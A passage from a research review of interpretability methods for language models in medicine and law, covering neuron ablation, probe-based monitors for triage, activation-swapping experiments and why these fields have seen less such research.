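They scored each neuron by estimating how much the probability of the right answer would fall without it:

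$$A_i=h_i\,\frac{\partial P(y\mid x)}{\partial h_i}$$

Here $h_i$ is the neuron's activity, and $P(y\mid x)$ is the probability of the right answer $y$ to question $x$. If a neuron has an activity of 2, and each unit of activity adds 0.03 to the probability, its score is 0.06. The researchers averaged each neuron's score over training questions, set the activity of the highest-scoring 0.5% of neurons to zero, and tested the model on new questions. The table shows some of the results.

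| Model and test | Accuracy, unchanged | Selected neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, US holdings | 70.8% | 0.2% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chinese law | 25.0% | 0.0% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, Swiss law exams | 14.2% | 1.4% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, physical common sense | 78.8% | 0.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, physical common sense | 11.2% | 23.1% | 38.9% |

The first row may not be strong evidence that the selected neurons carry out legal reasoning, because a score near zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers at all. A model that had lost only its legal knowledge could still guess, and it would be right about 20% of the time with five choices and about half the time on PIQA.

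The scoring formula makes this outcome likely. A model can give the right letter a high probability only if it is about to produce a letter, so neurons that help it follow the answer format will score highly whether or not they have anything to do with law.

Some of the unchanged models apparently had trouble with the format too. GPT-OSS-20B scored only 11.2% on a two-choice test, and switching off random neurons more than tripled its score. This may have made the model more likely to answer in a form that the scoring software recognised, but is unlikely to have improved its common sense. Many of the results, though not these, support the researchers' statement that random suppression left performance almost unchanged.

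#### What survives

The selected neurons clearly matter more than random ones in most of the tests. They also differ at least partly between tasks. In Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 E4B and GPT-OSS-20B, switching off the neurons for one task mostly preserved performance on the others. In the two Qwen3 models, it ruined performance on nearly all the others. When the researchers excluded the neurons shared by all seven tasks, switching off the rest mainly affected the task they were selected for, in every model. The shared neurons made up more than a third of those selected in Llama.

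In five of the seven models, the neurons selected for the Chinese, American and Swiss law tests overlapped relatively heavily. In three of those models, switching off the neurons for one test also tended to lower scores on the other two, though Onami and colleagues call this tendency weak. The tests use different languages and legal systems, so the overlap can't come only from shared vocabulary or the rules of one country.

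The overlap between American and Swiss law may still come from the format of the tests. All three legal tests are multiple-choice, and in four models their neurons also overlapped substantially with those for the medical questions and PIQA, which are multiple-choice too. Researchers could ask the same legal questions in multiple-choice and free-text form, and count wrong answers separately from unusable ones. If the overlap disappeared in the free-text answers, it would be due to the multiple-choice format.

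Even neurons that passed this test might only help a model recognise legal language. To connect them with precedent, researchers would need to show that suppressing them changes how the model treats a missing nondisclosure agreement without affecting its grammar or answer format. Suppressing the citation neurons, by contrast, sometimes made references more accurate.

### Using a probe to send cases to a human

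A probe can be useful even when nobody can use it to correct the model. Basu and colleagues suggest running one beside a triage model and sending the cases it flags to a human. For this purpose, the probe only has to be right about new patients, even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects. The confounds that weaken the claim about Qwen's knowledge therefore matter less, as long as the probe stays accurate on real messages.

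The workload would depend on how common hazards are. Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 messages and 6% are hazardous, the rate among real messages in the triage study. If a monitor caught 90% of the hazards and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, staff would review 148 messages, of which 54 would be hazards and 94 false alarms. The monitor would miss the other six hazards. Staff would have less work if they reviewed only the flagged messages that the model had called safe, but the clinic would then depend on the model to handle the other flagged messages properly.

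The monitor also has to outperform simpler alternatives. The triage probe did almost as well at layer 0 as at its best layer, so a classifier that used only the text might be nearly as good. It would also need less computation and work with closed models.

Liu tested a weaker monitor, a probe that predicted whether Llama's finished answer was correct. Its AUC on the test questions was 0.61, compared with 0.57 for the best measure based on the model's token probabilities. Asking the model to state its confidence gave an AUC of 0.635, but changing the prompt in this way lowered the model's accuracy by 5.7 points, whereas the probe did not change the answers.

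The 60% of answers that the probe scored as most reliable were 72.3% accurate, compared with 66.8% for all answers. If a human reviewed the other 40%, they would check 400 out of 1,000 answers, including about 166 of the model's 332 mistakes. A random sample of 400 would include about 133. Using the probe would therefore help, but about half of the mistakes would still go unreviewed.

*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) reports a similar problem in six models that write code. Probes could predict whether the code was correct, but not consistently better than the models' own confidence could, and steering did not reliably improve results.

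A monitor could also help choose between several answers to the same patient. Vaidyanathan and colleagues had a surgical trainee and a medical student compare pairs of a model's answers to questions about bones and muscles. The two raters preferred the answer with stronger activity in the matching disease direction only 56% of the time, which could be chance, but 76% of the time among the quarter of pairs with the largest differences in activity. This is promising for a monitor that ranks answers only when the difference in activity is large, but the result comes from two raters and one specialty.

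Fraile Navarro and colleagues warn that their features, which respond to medical content, are not a validated clinical monitor. Before using them as one, a hospital would have to set the threshold on one group of patients and test it on another. It would then have to run the monitor on incoming messages and check whether the monitor finds hazards that the model and the staff would otherwise miss.

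## Combining the methods to test one diagnosis and one precedent

Steering can show that a direction in a model's activations affects a diagnosis, but not whether it represents a suspected disease, a symptom or a general tendency to recommend a doctor. To separate these possibilities, researchers can write down the steps they think the model takes, predict what should happen if one step had a different value, and then make that change inside the model.

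### Swapping one step

The change is a form of activation patching. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of running a model on "The Colosseum is in" but replacing one activation with its value from "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the prompts, which could be the landmark, the country or the finished answer.

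An *interchange intervention* uses such a swap to test a hypothesis about the model's computation. Researchers write the hypothesis as a chain of steps, make the same swap in the chain and in the model, and compare the outputs. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) formally sets out the theory of the same name, under which a model implements a chain if matching swaps have the same effects in both.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task about two pairs of shapes. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The hypothesised chain checks each pair separately and then compares the results. Suppose input A shows two circles, then a star and a moon, while input B shows a square and a triangle, then two hearts. The answer is "no" for both inputs, because only one pair matches in each.

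Next, we move the result for the first pair from B to A. In the chain, both of A's pairs now count as mismatched, so the answer becomes "yes". If the network also switches to "yes", it can't simply have copied B's answer, which was "no".

Geiger and colleagues report that a small network trained on this task did follow the chain, although no separate groups of neurons held the two results. Researchers found them with *distributed alignment search*, which trains a mapping, in this case a rotation, that rewrites the activation vector in new coordinates so that a few of them carry the step. If a single direction $u$ of length 1 carries it, the swap turns A's vector $h_A$ into

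$$h_{\text{new}}=h_A+(u\cdot h_B-u\cdot h_A)\,u$$

If the value along $u$ is −2 for A and 3 for B, the swap adds $5u$ to A's vector and leaves the rest of it unchanged. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) credits a 2023 study with making the method practical for large language models.

The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, which *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) defines as the proportion of swaps after which the network and the chain give the same output:

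$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{swaps with the predicted output}}{\text{all swaps}}$$

In the shapes task, about half of all random swaps should leave the answer unchanged, so a swap that did nothing would still score about 50%. Researchers should therefore report separate scores for swaps that should change the answer and swaps that shouldn't.

### Swapping a suspected disease

The hypothesis is that a model uses the patient's findings to suspect a disease, then uses that suspicion to choose its next question. When researchers suppressed Claude 3.5 Haiku's preeclampsia features, its next question changed. Replacing those features with the features of another diagnosis allows a more exact prediction than suppression, which only removes a diagnosis.

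One contrast pair describes a 30-year-old woman who has lost weight although she is eating more than usual. In one version she is also constantly thirsty, which suggests diabetes, and a good next question is whether she is urinating more often. In the other version her hands tremble, which suggests an overactive thyroid, and a good next question is whether she feels hot when other people don't. A model could choose both questions correctly by inferring the disease, or by linking the word "thirsty" to urination and "tremble" to heat.

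Researchers could make the swap at the last token of the case description, where the activations can't depend on the question that follows. They could then ask two different questions after the same swap. The table shows what to expect if they move the suspected disease from the trembling patient to the thirsty one.

| What happens in the model | Next symptom to ask about | First blood test |
|---|---|---|
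| It uses the suspected disease for both answers | Feeling hot | Thyroid hormones |
| It goes directly from the findings to each answer | Urinating often | Blood sugar |
| The swap carries only an association with heat | Feeling hot | Blood sugar |

The result could also be mixed. In an invented example, the probability of asking about heat might rise from 5% to 60%, while the probability of asking about urination falls from 80% to 25%. This would suggest that the suspected disease has a strong effect but that a direct path from "thirsty" still contributes.

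The swapped activations might represent the tremor instead of the disease. To check, researchers could take activations from the case of a thyroid patient who has bulging eyes and no tremor. If the model's question is still about heat, the tremor can't be the reason. Researchers could also use the case of a patient whose tremor comes with stiffness and slow movement, which suggests Parkinson's disease. If this swap also leads to a question about heat, the activations probably represent the tremor.

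If researchers make the swap after the model has read the question, they risk moving a finished answer. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) reports that in two-step arithmetic, a swap meant to move an intermediate result mainly made the other problem's final answer more likely. But the model may not work out the disease until it reads the question, so if an earlier swap, at the end of the description, has no effect, that is weak evidence that the model skips the disease.

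#### What researchers have tried in medicine

The closest published medical experiment swapped a patient's gender. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, prompted OLMo, an open seven-billion-parameter model, to write short patient descriptions. In these descriptions, 98% of the sarcoidosis patients and 94% of the multiple sclerosis patients were women, compared with about 64% and 76% in US studies.

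The researchers replaced one layer's MLP activations at the end of the disease's name with those for "Male" from the sentence "The patient is Male". The new activations didn't change the patient's gender at their ordinary strength, but doubling them made every patient a man. Activations from the word "prostate" in a prompt about prostate cancer had the same effect when scaled up, although that prompt didn't state the patient's gender.

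This is good evidence that the activations can control a medically relevant property. But a strict interchange intervention uses only values that arise in ordinary runs, so doubling them makes the experiment partly a test of steering. Gender is also a simpler target than a suspected disease, which the model has to infer from several findings. No published study appears to have swapped a suspected disease and checked the next question against a written chain, so that part of the design is a proposal.

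### Swapping a precedent's status

In the legal chain, later court decisions determine whether a case is good law or overruled, and this status determines whether a lawyer can rely on it. The case's name and fame shouldn't matter. For more than a quarter of the opinions in the overruling study, even the best models failed to name the overruled case, so researchers should start with short passages about invented cases.

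One version of a contrast pair could read, "The court considered *Harlow v. Penn* and *Marsh v. Dell*. It overruled the former and reaffirmed the latter." The other version would reaffirm *Harlow* and overrule *Marsh*. The prompt then asks whether a lawyer can rely on *Harlow* for a particular point of law. For half the passages, the prompt should ask about *Marsh* instead, so that the model has to connect the ruling to the right case and can't answer from the word "overruled" or its place in the sentence alone.

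Researchers could vary the case's fame by adding that later courts have cited it either 4,000 times or only twice. They would then swap the activations that seem to carry the case's status. Some swaps give the same result whether those activations carry status or fame, as the table shows.

| Case that supplies the activations | Case the prompt asks about | Prediction if they carry status | Prediction if they carry fame |
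|---|---|---|---|
| Famous, overruled | Obscure, good law | Don't rely on it | Rely on it |
| Obscure, good law | Famous, overruled | Rely on it | Don't rely on it |
| Obscure, overruled | Famous, good law | Don't rely on it | Don't rely on it |

In an invented example, researchers make 100 swaps of each of the three kinds and get the result that status predicts 5, 8 and 90 times. On the first two kinds, which can distinguish status from fame, the score is only 6.5%, and the success on the third kind suggests that the activations carry fame. The overall score is 34%, which might be mistaken for weak evidence that they carry status.

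Swapping activations between two cases with the same status but different names should not change the answer. If it does, the activations probably contain information about the case's identity.

Researchers could then test real decisions such as *Abood*, the overruled case about union fees. The results would be harder to interpret, because what the model memorized from older writing about the case may override the status given in the prompt. A swap could therefore fail even if the model does represent status.

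Published studies have tried less of the legal design than of the medical one. Zhang and Ashley decoded trade-secret factors and proposed suppressing or amplifying the features that respond to them, to test whether a model's outputs depend on those features, but they didn't run that test. No published study appears to have swapped a case's status inside a model.

### Controls

Researchers should first check that the model can do the task without any swap. They should also test each step separately, because a model may get both steps right on their own and still fail to combine them. For example, they could ask which disease the trembling patient probably has, and then what to ask someone with a suspected thyroid problem.

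Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, demonstrated this in a small model trained from scratch on invented facts. The model had to combine "A leads to B" with "B leads to C" to get from A to C. It learned to do this for new combinations, but failed when the second fact had appeared in training only on its own. Its lower layers still represented B correctly, but its upper layers hadn't learned to use that representation to reach C. If a diagnostic model fails in the same way, more facts about thyroid disease may not help.

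In the same study, the researchers replaced the activations for B with those from a different fact that also led to B. Once the model had learned to combine the facts, it usually still gave the right answer, but it failed when they replaced the activations with noise. A similar check for diagnosis would swap the activations for the suspected disease between two patients who share it, which shouldn't change the model's next question.

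The remaining controls deal with other ways to get a misleading score:

- A words-only baseline shows whether the texts give away the answer. *Repair Before Reinforce* (2026) instructs a model to write medical exam questions that require an intermediate concept and that no direct link can answer. Those are useful rules for writing test cases, but researchers still have to check that the cases follow them.
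- Random swaps show how often the predicted answer appears by accident. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, random replacements corrected 31% of a model's wrong yes-or-no answers, because scrambling its activations made it lean towards "yes". In a legal test with yes-or-no answers, a score of 35% might therefore mean very little.
- A swap that should certainly work shows whether the procedure can detect an effect. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) swapped activations between examples with different answers and recovered 96% to 104% of each model's ordinary accuracy at the best layer.
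- Doctors and lawyers should check the labels before anyone sees the results. Several next questions may be reasonable for one patient, and a court may overrule a decision on one point but leave the rest standing.

Contrast pairs should also make the effect of a swap easier to interpret. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and Mueller, 2026) shows that the measured effect includes interactions with other parts of the model, and that these interactions grow with the distance between the original and replacement activations. They should therefore be smaller when the two patients are nearly identical than when one is a child with a rash and the other is a pensioner with chest pain.

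### Can a mapping make any model fit?

Distributed alignment search trains a mapping until the swaps work, so the mapping might be doing the reasoning instead of the model. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, a flexible enough mapping can make any network that solves a task fit any algorithm for that task. Roughly, the activations still contain all the information in the input, so the mapping can calculate a step missing from the network and then set the activations to produce the desired output.

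They also showed that this can happen in practice. They gave language models sentences to complete, such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". With a flexible mapping, the swaps gave the predicted result almost every time, even in untrained models with random weights. A score of nearly 100% on the thyroid test could therefore come from a model that has learned no medicine.

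Geiger and colleagues accept the proof but reply that such a mapping lets researchers control a network but might not explain it well. A good explanation should also predict what the network does in new situations. The mango experiments support this reply, because the mapping failed on test sentences with names that weren't in its training data.

The legal test can apply this standard strictly. "Overruled" means the same thing in every case, so researchers can train the mapping on one set of invented cases and test it on new ones. The medical test is less straightforward, because a direction that separates diabetes from thyroid disease may carry no information about asthma. A fairer test would keep the same diseases and use new findings and new questions about them.

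Another reply is to allow only simple linear mappings, such as rotations. In the mango experiments, these fitted the fully trained model much better than the untrained one. But in *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that linear mappings can also create false steps. They used Pythia, an open model with one billion parameters, and an absurd rule that a man takes the verb "is" and a woman takes "are". A linear mapping made swaps follow the rule, even on sentences left out of its training, by connecting a direction that distinguishes men from women to an unrelated direction that controls the verb. So success on new examples doesn't rule out a false step.

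A much more plausible hypothesis gave the same result. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might represent the 1 that people carry from the units to the tens. Using a mapping slightly more flexible than a rotation, the researchers found two dimensions in which they could swap this supposed carry and change the answer from 91 to 81. But removing those dimensions lowered the model's accuracy on such sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model barely needed them, although another part may have compensated for their loss.

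Researchers could apply the same check to the thyroid test by removing the suspected-disease direction and giving the model ordinary thyroid cases. If the model still generates a question about feeling hot, the successful swaps may have used a connection that the model doesn't normally use. Researchers should also look at where the model's representations of unaltered cases fall along that direction. In a genuine case of subject-verb agreement, the representations of ordinary sentences already lay in the region that produced their own verb. Those of ordinary thyroid cases should likewise lie in the region that produces the question about heat.

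## Why medicine and law have had less interpretability research

Researchers have swapped intermediate steps inside models that add numbers or choose a verb, but no one appears to have published a study doing this with a suspected disease or a precedent's status. Onami and colleagues, who switched off neurons for legal questions, write that there has been "very little research" on interpreting how models reason outside mathematics. Sim and Chen report "remarkably few studies" of reasoning behaviour in medical models, counting studies of written explanations as well as activations. Neither group bases its statement on a numerical comparison.

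### How large is the gap?

*Large Language Model Architectures in Health Care* (Leiser, Guse and Sunyaev, 2025) reviewed 114 studies found in a January 2024 search. Of these, 89 examined whether a model's answers were correct and only five examined interpretability, which the review defines as retracing the inner mechanics of a model's reasoning. The search predates the medical studies that use sparse autoencoders or attribution graphs. It also covers only health care, and a review of models used in mathematics might likewise have found more studies of accuracy than of interpretability.

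In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) made a later count across several subjects. They collected 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 on models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and used GPT-4o to identify those whose main claims depend on that reasoning being a true account of how the model works.

| Subject | Papers | Papers that depend on written reasoning |
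|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 35 | 14 (40%) |
| Autonomous systems | 37 | 14 (38%) |
| Law and finance | 13 | 3 (23%) |
| All subjects | 1,000 | 217 (21.7%) |

Law and finance together made up just over 1% of the papers, so law is scarce even in research that needs no access to a model's internals. If medical papers had matched the overall rate, about eight of the 35 would have depended on written reasoning, and chance alone would produce 14 or more only about 1% of the time. Medical researchers may be using written explanations as a substitute for looking inside the model, but this is a guess, because they might not have examined activations anyway.

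Interpretability research is also young. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted papers at five leading AI conferences. Papers on mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside models, grew 3.7-fold to 100 in 2025, about 0.5% of that year's total. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, used a broader definition and built a database of about 13,000 papers and blog posts on how AI models work.

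Interpretability research in medicine has been catching up. Marinescu and colleagues mapped medical knowledge in five models in October 2025, and in 2026 other teams looked inside models for triage, cancer staging, hospital notes and disease groups. Liu, Liu and Wright (2026) also used sparse autoencoders in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*. The complaint about neglect now applies more to law, which has far fewer studies. These include Onami and colleagues' work on neurons, Zhang and Ashley's on trade-secret factors, and Naboulsi's probe for fake citations, which also covered science and medicine.

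### Missing tools and computing costs

Basu and colleagues studied missed hazards in Qwen 2.5 7B and reported that no ready-made sparse autoencoder was available for the model. They trained their own, but it worked poorly, so the lack of a ready-made tool weakened this medical study.

Metzger and colleagues estimate that training a sparse autoencoder on tens of billions of tokens typically takes 500 to 3,000 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one hour's use of a single AI chip. They put the cost at $1,000 to $4,000 at cloud prices from March 2026. Each autoencoder covers one layer, so a team that needs all 32 layers of a medium-sized open model would pay roughly $32,000 to $128,000.

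Transcoders for a small model take less computing power to train. Tan and colleagues estimated that training a set from scratch takes about 210 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, and a billion tokens of text. They instead adapted existing transcoders to their medical version of Gemma 2 2B, which took 0.2 hours and a million tokens. The adapted transcoders reproduced the model's output about as well as ones trained from scratch.

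The saving of more than a thousandfold is possible only if someone has already trained transcoders for the original model. Tan and colleagues also kept the model's attention parts unchanged during fine-tuning, and their mathematical argument for the shortcut relies on this. A hospital that fine-tuned a whole model in the usual way would have to check whether adapting the transcoders still worked.

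These demands are well documented, but they don't explain why mathematics gets more attention, because a researcher studying arithmetic in the same model would face them too. They put medicine and law at a disadvantage mainly when researchers want to study a specialised model, for which the ready-made tools may not work. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* points out that methods based on individual neurons are easier to apply to small models, because the largest require too much computation. This helps to explain the size of the models in these studies, but not the choice of subject.

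Interpretability research may also be getting less laborious. Wang and colleagues' database is part of a system of AI agents that plans and runs interpretability experiments with 32 standard methods. The team gave the system the main claims of 16 papers and asked it to test them without seeing the papers. Human experts gave its work average scores of 83% to 92% on four measures of reliability. The papers covered nine topics, including safety, emotion and scientific models, but not medicine or law. The agents might do worse on clinical questions, where mistakes in the test cases are harder for a programmer to notice.

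### Experts who disagree

A computer can check whether 36 plus 59 is 95, and whether the units digit is right along the way, but a person usually has to judge whether a diagnosis followed from the findings. Metzger and colleagues note that research teams must hire doctors to name medical features, which is slow and expensive, and that the doctors may disagree.

Liu measured this kind of disagreement in his study of Llama's mistakes on medical exam questions. Two fourth-year clinical students sorted mistakes into three groups: missing knowledge, faulty logic, and slips on questions that the model usually got right. Their agreement was 0.61 on a scale called *kappa*, which corrects for lucky agreement:

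$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means they agree no more often than chance, and 1 means they agree on every case. If both students had used the three groups equally often, they would have agreed on a third of the cases by chance, and a kappa of 0.61 would mean that they agreed on about 74% of the cases.

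They agreed on which mistakes were slips in 94% of cases. Most of their disagreements were about whether the model lacked a fact or had drawn a bad conclusion from facts it had, which is the most important distinction for a study of reasoning. Practising doctors might agree more often. Using language models instead of people doesn't solve the problem, since the corresponding kappa for language models was only 0.30.

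The cost of experts also affects medical research outside interpretability. Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026) report in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* that this cost leads many developers to train medical models on reasoning written by stronger models instead of by doctors. Researchers can sometimes get good labels cheaply, however. Zhang and Ashley's language models labelled trade-secret passages almost as people would have, but only because legal scholars had already produced a catalogue of factors. A team studying how doctors rule out a diagnosis would first have to agree on what to label.

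### Private records and differing laws

Onami and colleagues say that privacy and trade secrets make it impossible to build a complete collection of legal problems. Patient records raise the same difficulty. Several of the medical studies rely on one database from a single Boston hospital, so their features may reflect that hospital's practices. Basu and colleagues published the triage cases that a physician wrote for them, but they share the real patient messages only on request. Other researchers can therefore more easily re-examine the physician's cases, which are less like the messages a clinic receives.

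Privacy limits tests on realistic cases more than it limits interpretability research in general. Exam questions and most court judgments are public, researchers can write their own contrast pairs, and a hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records elsewhere. Client confidentiality may hide material more useful than judgments, such as a lawyer's notes on why a promising precedent didn't fit. No study appears to have tested whether the lack of such notes holds back research.

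Differences between legal systems are a more serious obstacle. Onami and colleagues note that what a model learns about one country's law often doesn't apply in another, and *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) adds that reasoning also differs between fields such as criminal, contract and human rights law. Studying a model's circuit for addition is useful wherever people add, but studying its circuit for applying American trade-secret precedents might reveal little about how it handles a Swiss contract.

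Legal answers are also harder to grade. A question may have several good answers, and in a new kind of dispute both sides may have rights worth protecting. Onami and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions because, they say, researchers haven't agreed on how to grade open-ended legal answers. As a result, it is unclear whether some of their "legal" neurons respond to law or to the answer format. Their study is the best-documented case of a characteristic of law limiting an interpretability experiment.

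The same difficulty affects tests that don't look inside a model. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* describes the forecasting of court decisions as "heavily understudied" compared with reasoning in logic, mathematics and code. A lack of autoencoders is therefore probably not the main problem, because it would hold back only studies of activations.

### Closed models and exact answers

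Medical researchers have mostly studied closed models. In Leiser and colleagues' review, GPT models accounted for 139 of the 259 model uses. GPT-3.5 appeared 74 times and GPT-4 41 times, while Llama, an open model, appeared 10 times. These figures are nearly three years old, but they show a real barrier to interpretability research.

Researchers who study how models do mathematics can't inspect closed models either, but they may have less need to. How any model carries a 1 in addition is interesting in itself, so they can study a small open model. A hospital wants to know about the model its doctors use, and may see little point in a study of a different one. This explanation is plausible, but no survey of researchers or hospitals appears to support it.

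Mathematics also suits interpretability methods. If researchers replace one number in a sum, they know exactly how the answer should change. Arithmetic prompts are short, which keeps attribution graphs small, and researchers can mark thousands of answers automatically. In medicine, an experimental intervention can change the model's answer without making it clearly right or wrong.

Another guess is that journals, conferences and funders reward the tidier problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) is named after an AI mathematics olympiad, which hints at organised encouragement for work on such problems. But one example can't show that comparable medical or legal projects struggle to find funding or a publisher. Success may also attract more work to the same subject, since a new method is easiest to test on a problem that others have already explained.

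### Could outcome trials be enough?

Patients benefit from the right treatment whether or not anyone can explain how a model chose it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before researchers discovered how it relieves pain. The philosopher Alex John London applies this argument to medical AI, saying that proof of accuracy can matter more than an explanation. According to Basu and colleagues, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam went further in 2021, arguing that current methods of explaining medical AI offer "false hope" because an explanation added afterwards doesn't reliably reveal when the model is wrong.

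Metzger and colleagues, who favour interpretability, cite two reviews of clinical trials to support their claim that AI-assisted care consistently did better than care by humans alone. Such trials can show a benefit without examining a model's activations. The reviews date from 2022 and 2024, so they provide little evidence about today's language models, but the same kind of trial could test these newer models.

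The shortage of medical research would also matter less if general findings carried over to medicine. Liu found partial support for this in Llama. His probe for slips, trained on medical questions, had a balanced accuracy of 61.4% on science and mathematics questions, where guessing would give 50%. A probe trained on the science and mathematics questions reached 70.0%. Onami and colleagues found that Llama had many neurons that mattered for all seven of their tasks, while GPT-OSS-20B had none. Research on mathematics may therefore help researchers decide where to look in a medical model, but they would still need to test it on medical cases.

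The strongest argument against relying on trials alone is that a trial measures results only in the places and patients it includes. A model that learned to predict deaths from the layout of one hospital's notes could do well in a trial there and fail at another hospital. Researchers can look for such faults inside a model before any trial, as Mu and Chen did with small clinical models.

Outcome trials are also harder to run in law. A client can't argue the same case both with and without the model's advice, and a good argument may lose for reasons unrelated to the model. Researchers could randomly assign tools to law firms, but they would still need lawyers to judge the work. London's argument is therefore weaker for legal tools than for medical ones.

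*Explainability in the age of large language models for healthcare* (Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu, 2025) argues that developers must solve the problem of explainability before hospitals use language models widely. The evidence so far doesn't justify making that a general condition. Basu and colleagues' interventions corrected only a minority of missed hazards, and an attribution graph covers only one prompt. Interpretability is more useful for finding suspected faults, which researchers can then test on patients' records or in a trial.

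### Models that are interpretable by design

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects both black boxes and explanations added to them afterwards. Basu and colleagues summarise her 2019 argument as a call for models that people can understand from the start whenever the stakes are high. An example of such a model is a risk score that adds two points for one finding and one point for another. A doctor can see every step and notice if the score leaves out a patient's allergy.

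Rudin's approach works best where experts can list the relevant facts in advance. A points system can't read a rambling message from a patient or compare a new dispute with a long judgment. Her argument also gives limited support to research on language models, since someone who accepts it might conclude that hospitals should stop using these models for serious decisions and that tracing their circuits is a distraction.

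Steerling-8B, the model with named medical concepts in the triage study, was designed to combine the two approaches, but changing its hazard concepts had no special effect. Basu and colleagues cite earlier research in which information bypassed the named concepts in such models. Readable concepts therefore make a model interpretable by design only if its answers depend on them.

### What regulators expect

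In March 2026 Basu and colleagues summarised official expectations in the European Union and the United States. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". In draft guidance issued in 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration emphasises transparency throughout a product's life and expects clinicians to be able to identify a model's errors. The American guidance concerns software in medical devices, so it doesn't cover a lawyer's research tool.

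Basu and colleagues argue that these expectations assume interpretability lets people correct errors as well as detect them, and that their failed interventions cast doubt on this assumption. But the requirements they describe are about noticing errors, which a clinic could do with a probe that flags suspicious cases, a second reader, or regular checks against patients' outcomes. A nurse who notices a missed emergency can overrule the model without changing its activations. The triage results are a reason to doubt steering as a safeguard, but not human oversight in general.

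A company might instead try to meet such expectations by showing users the model's written reasoning. Barez and colleagues found that 31 of the 1,000 papers they examined relied on written reasoning for purposes such as human oversight or arguing that a system was safe to deploy. They recommend continuing to use it for communication and monitoring, but testing whether it reflects the model's computation before treating it as an explanation.
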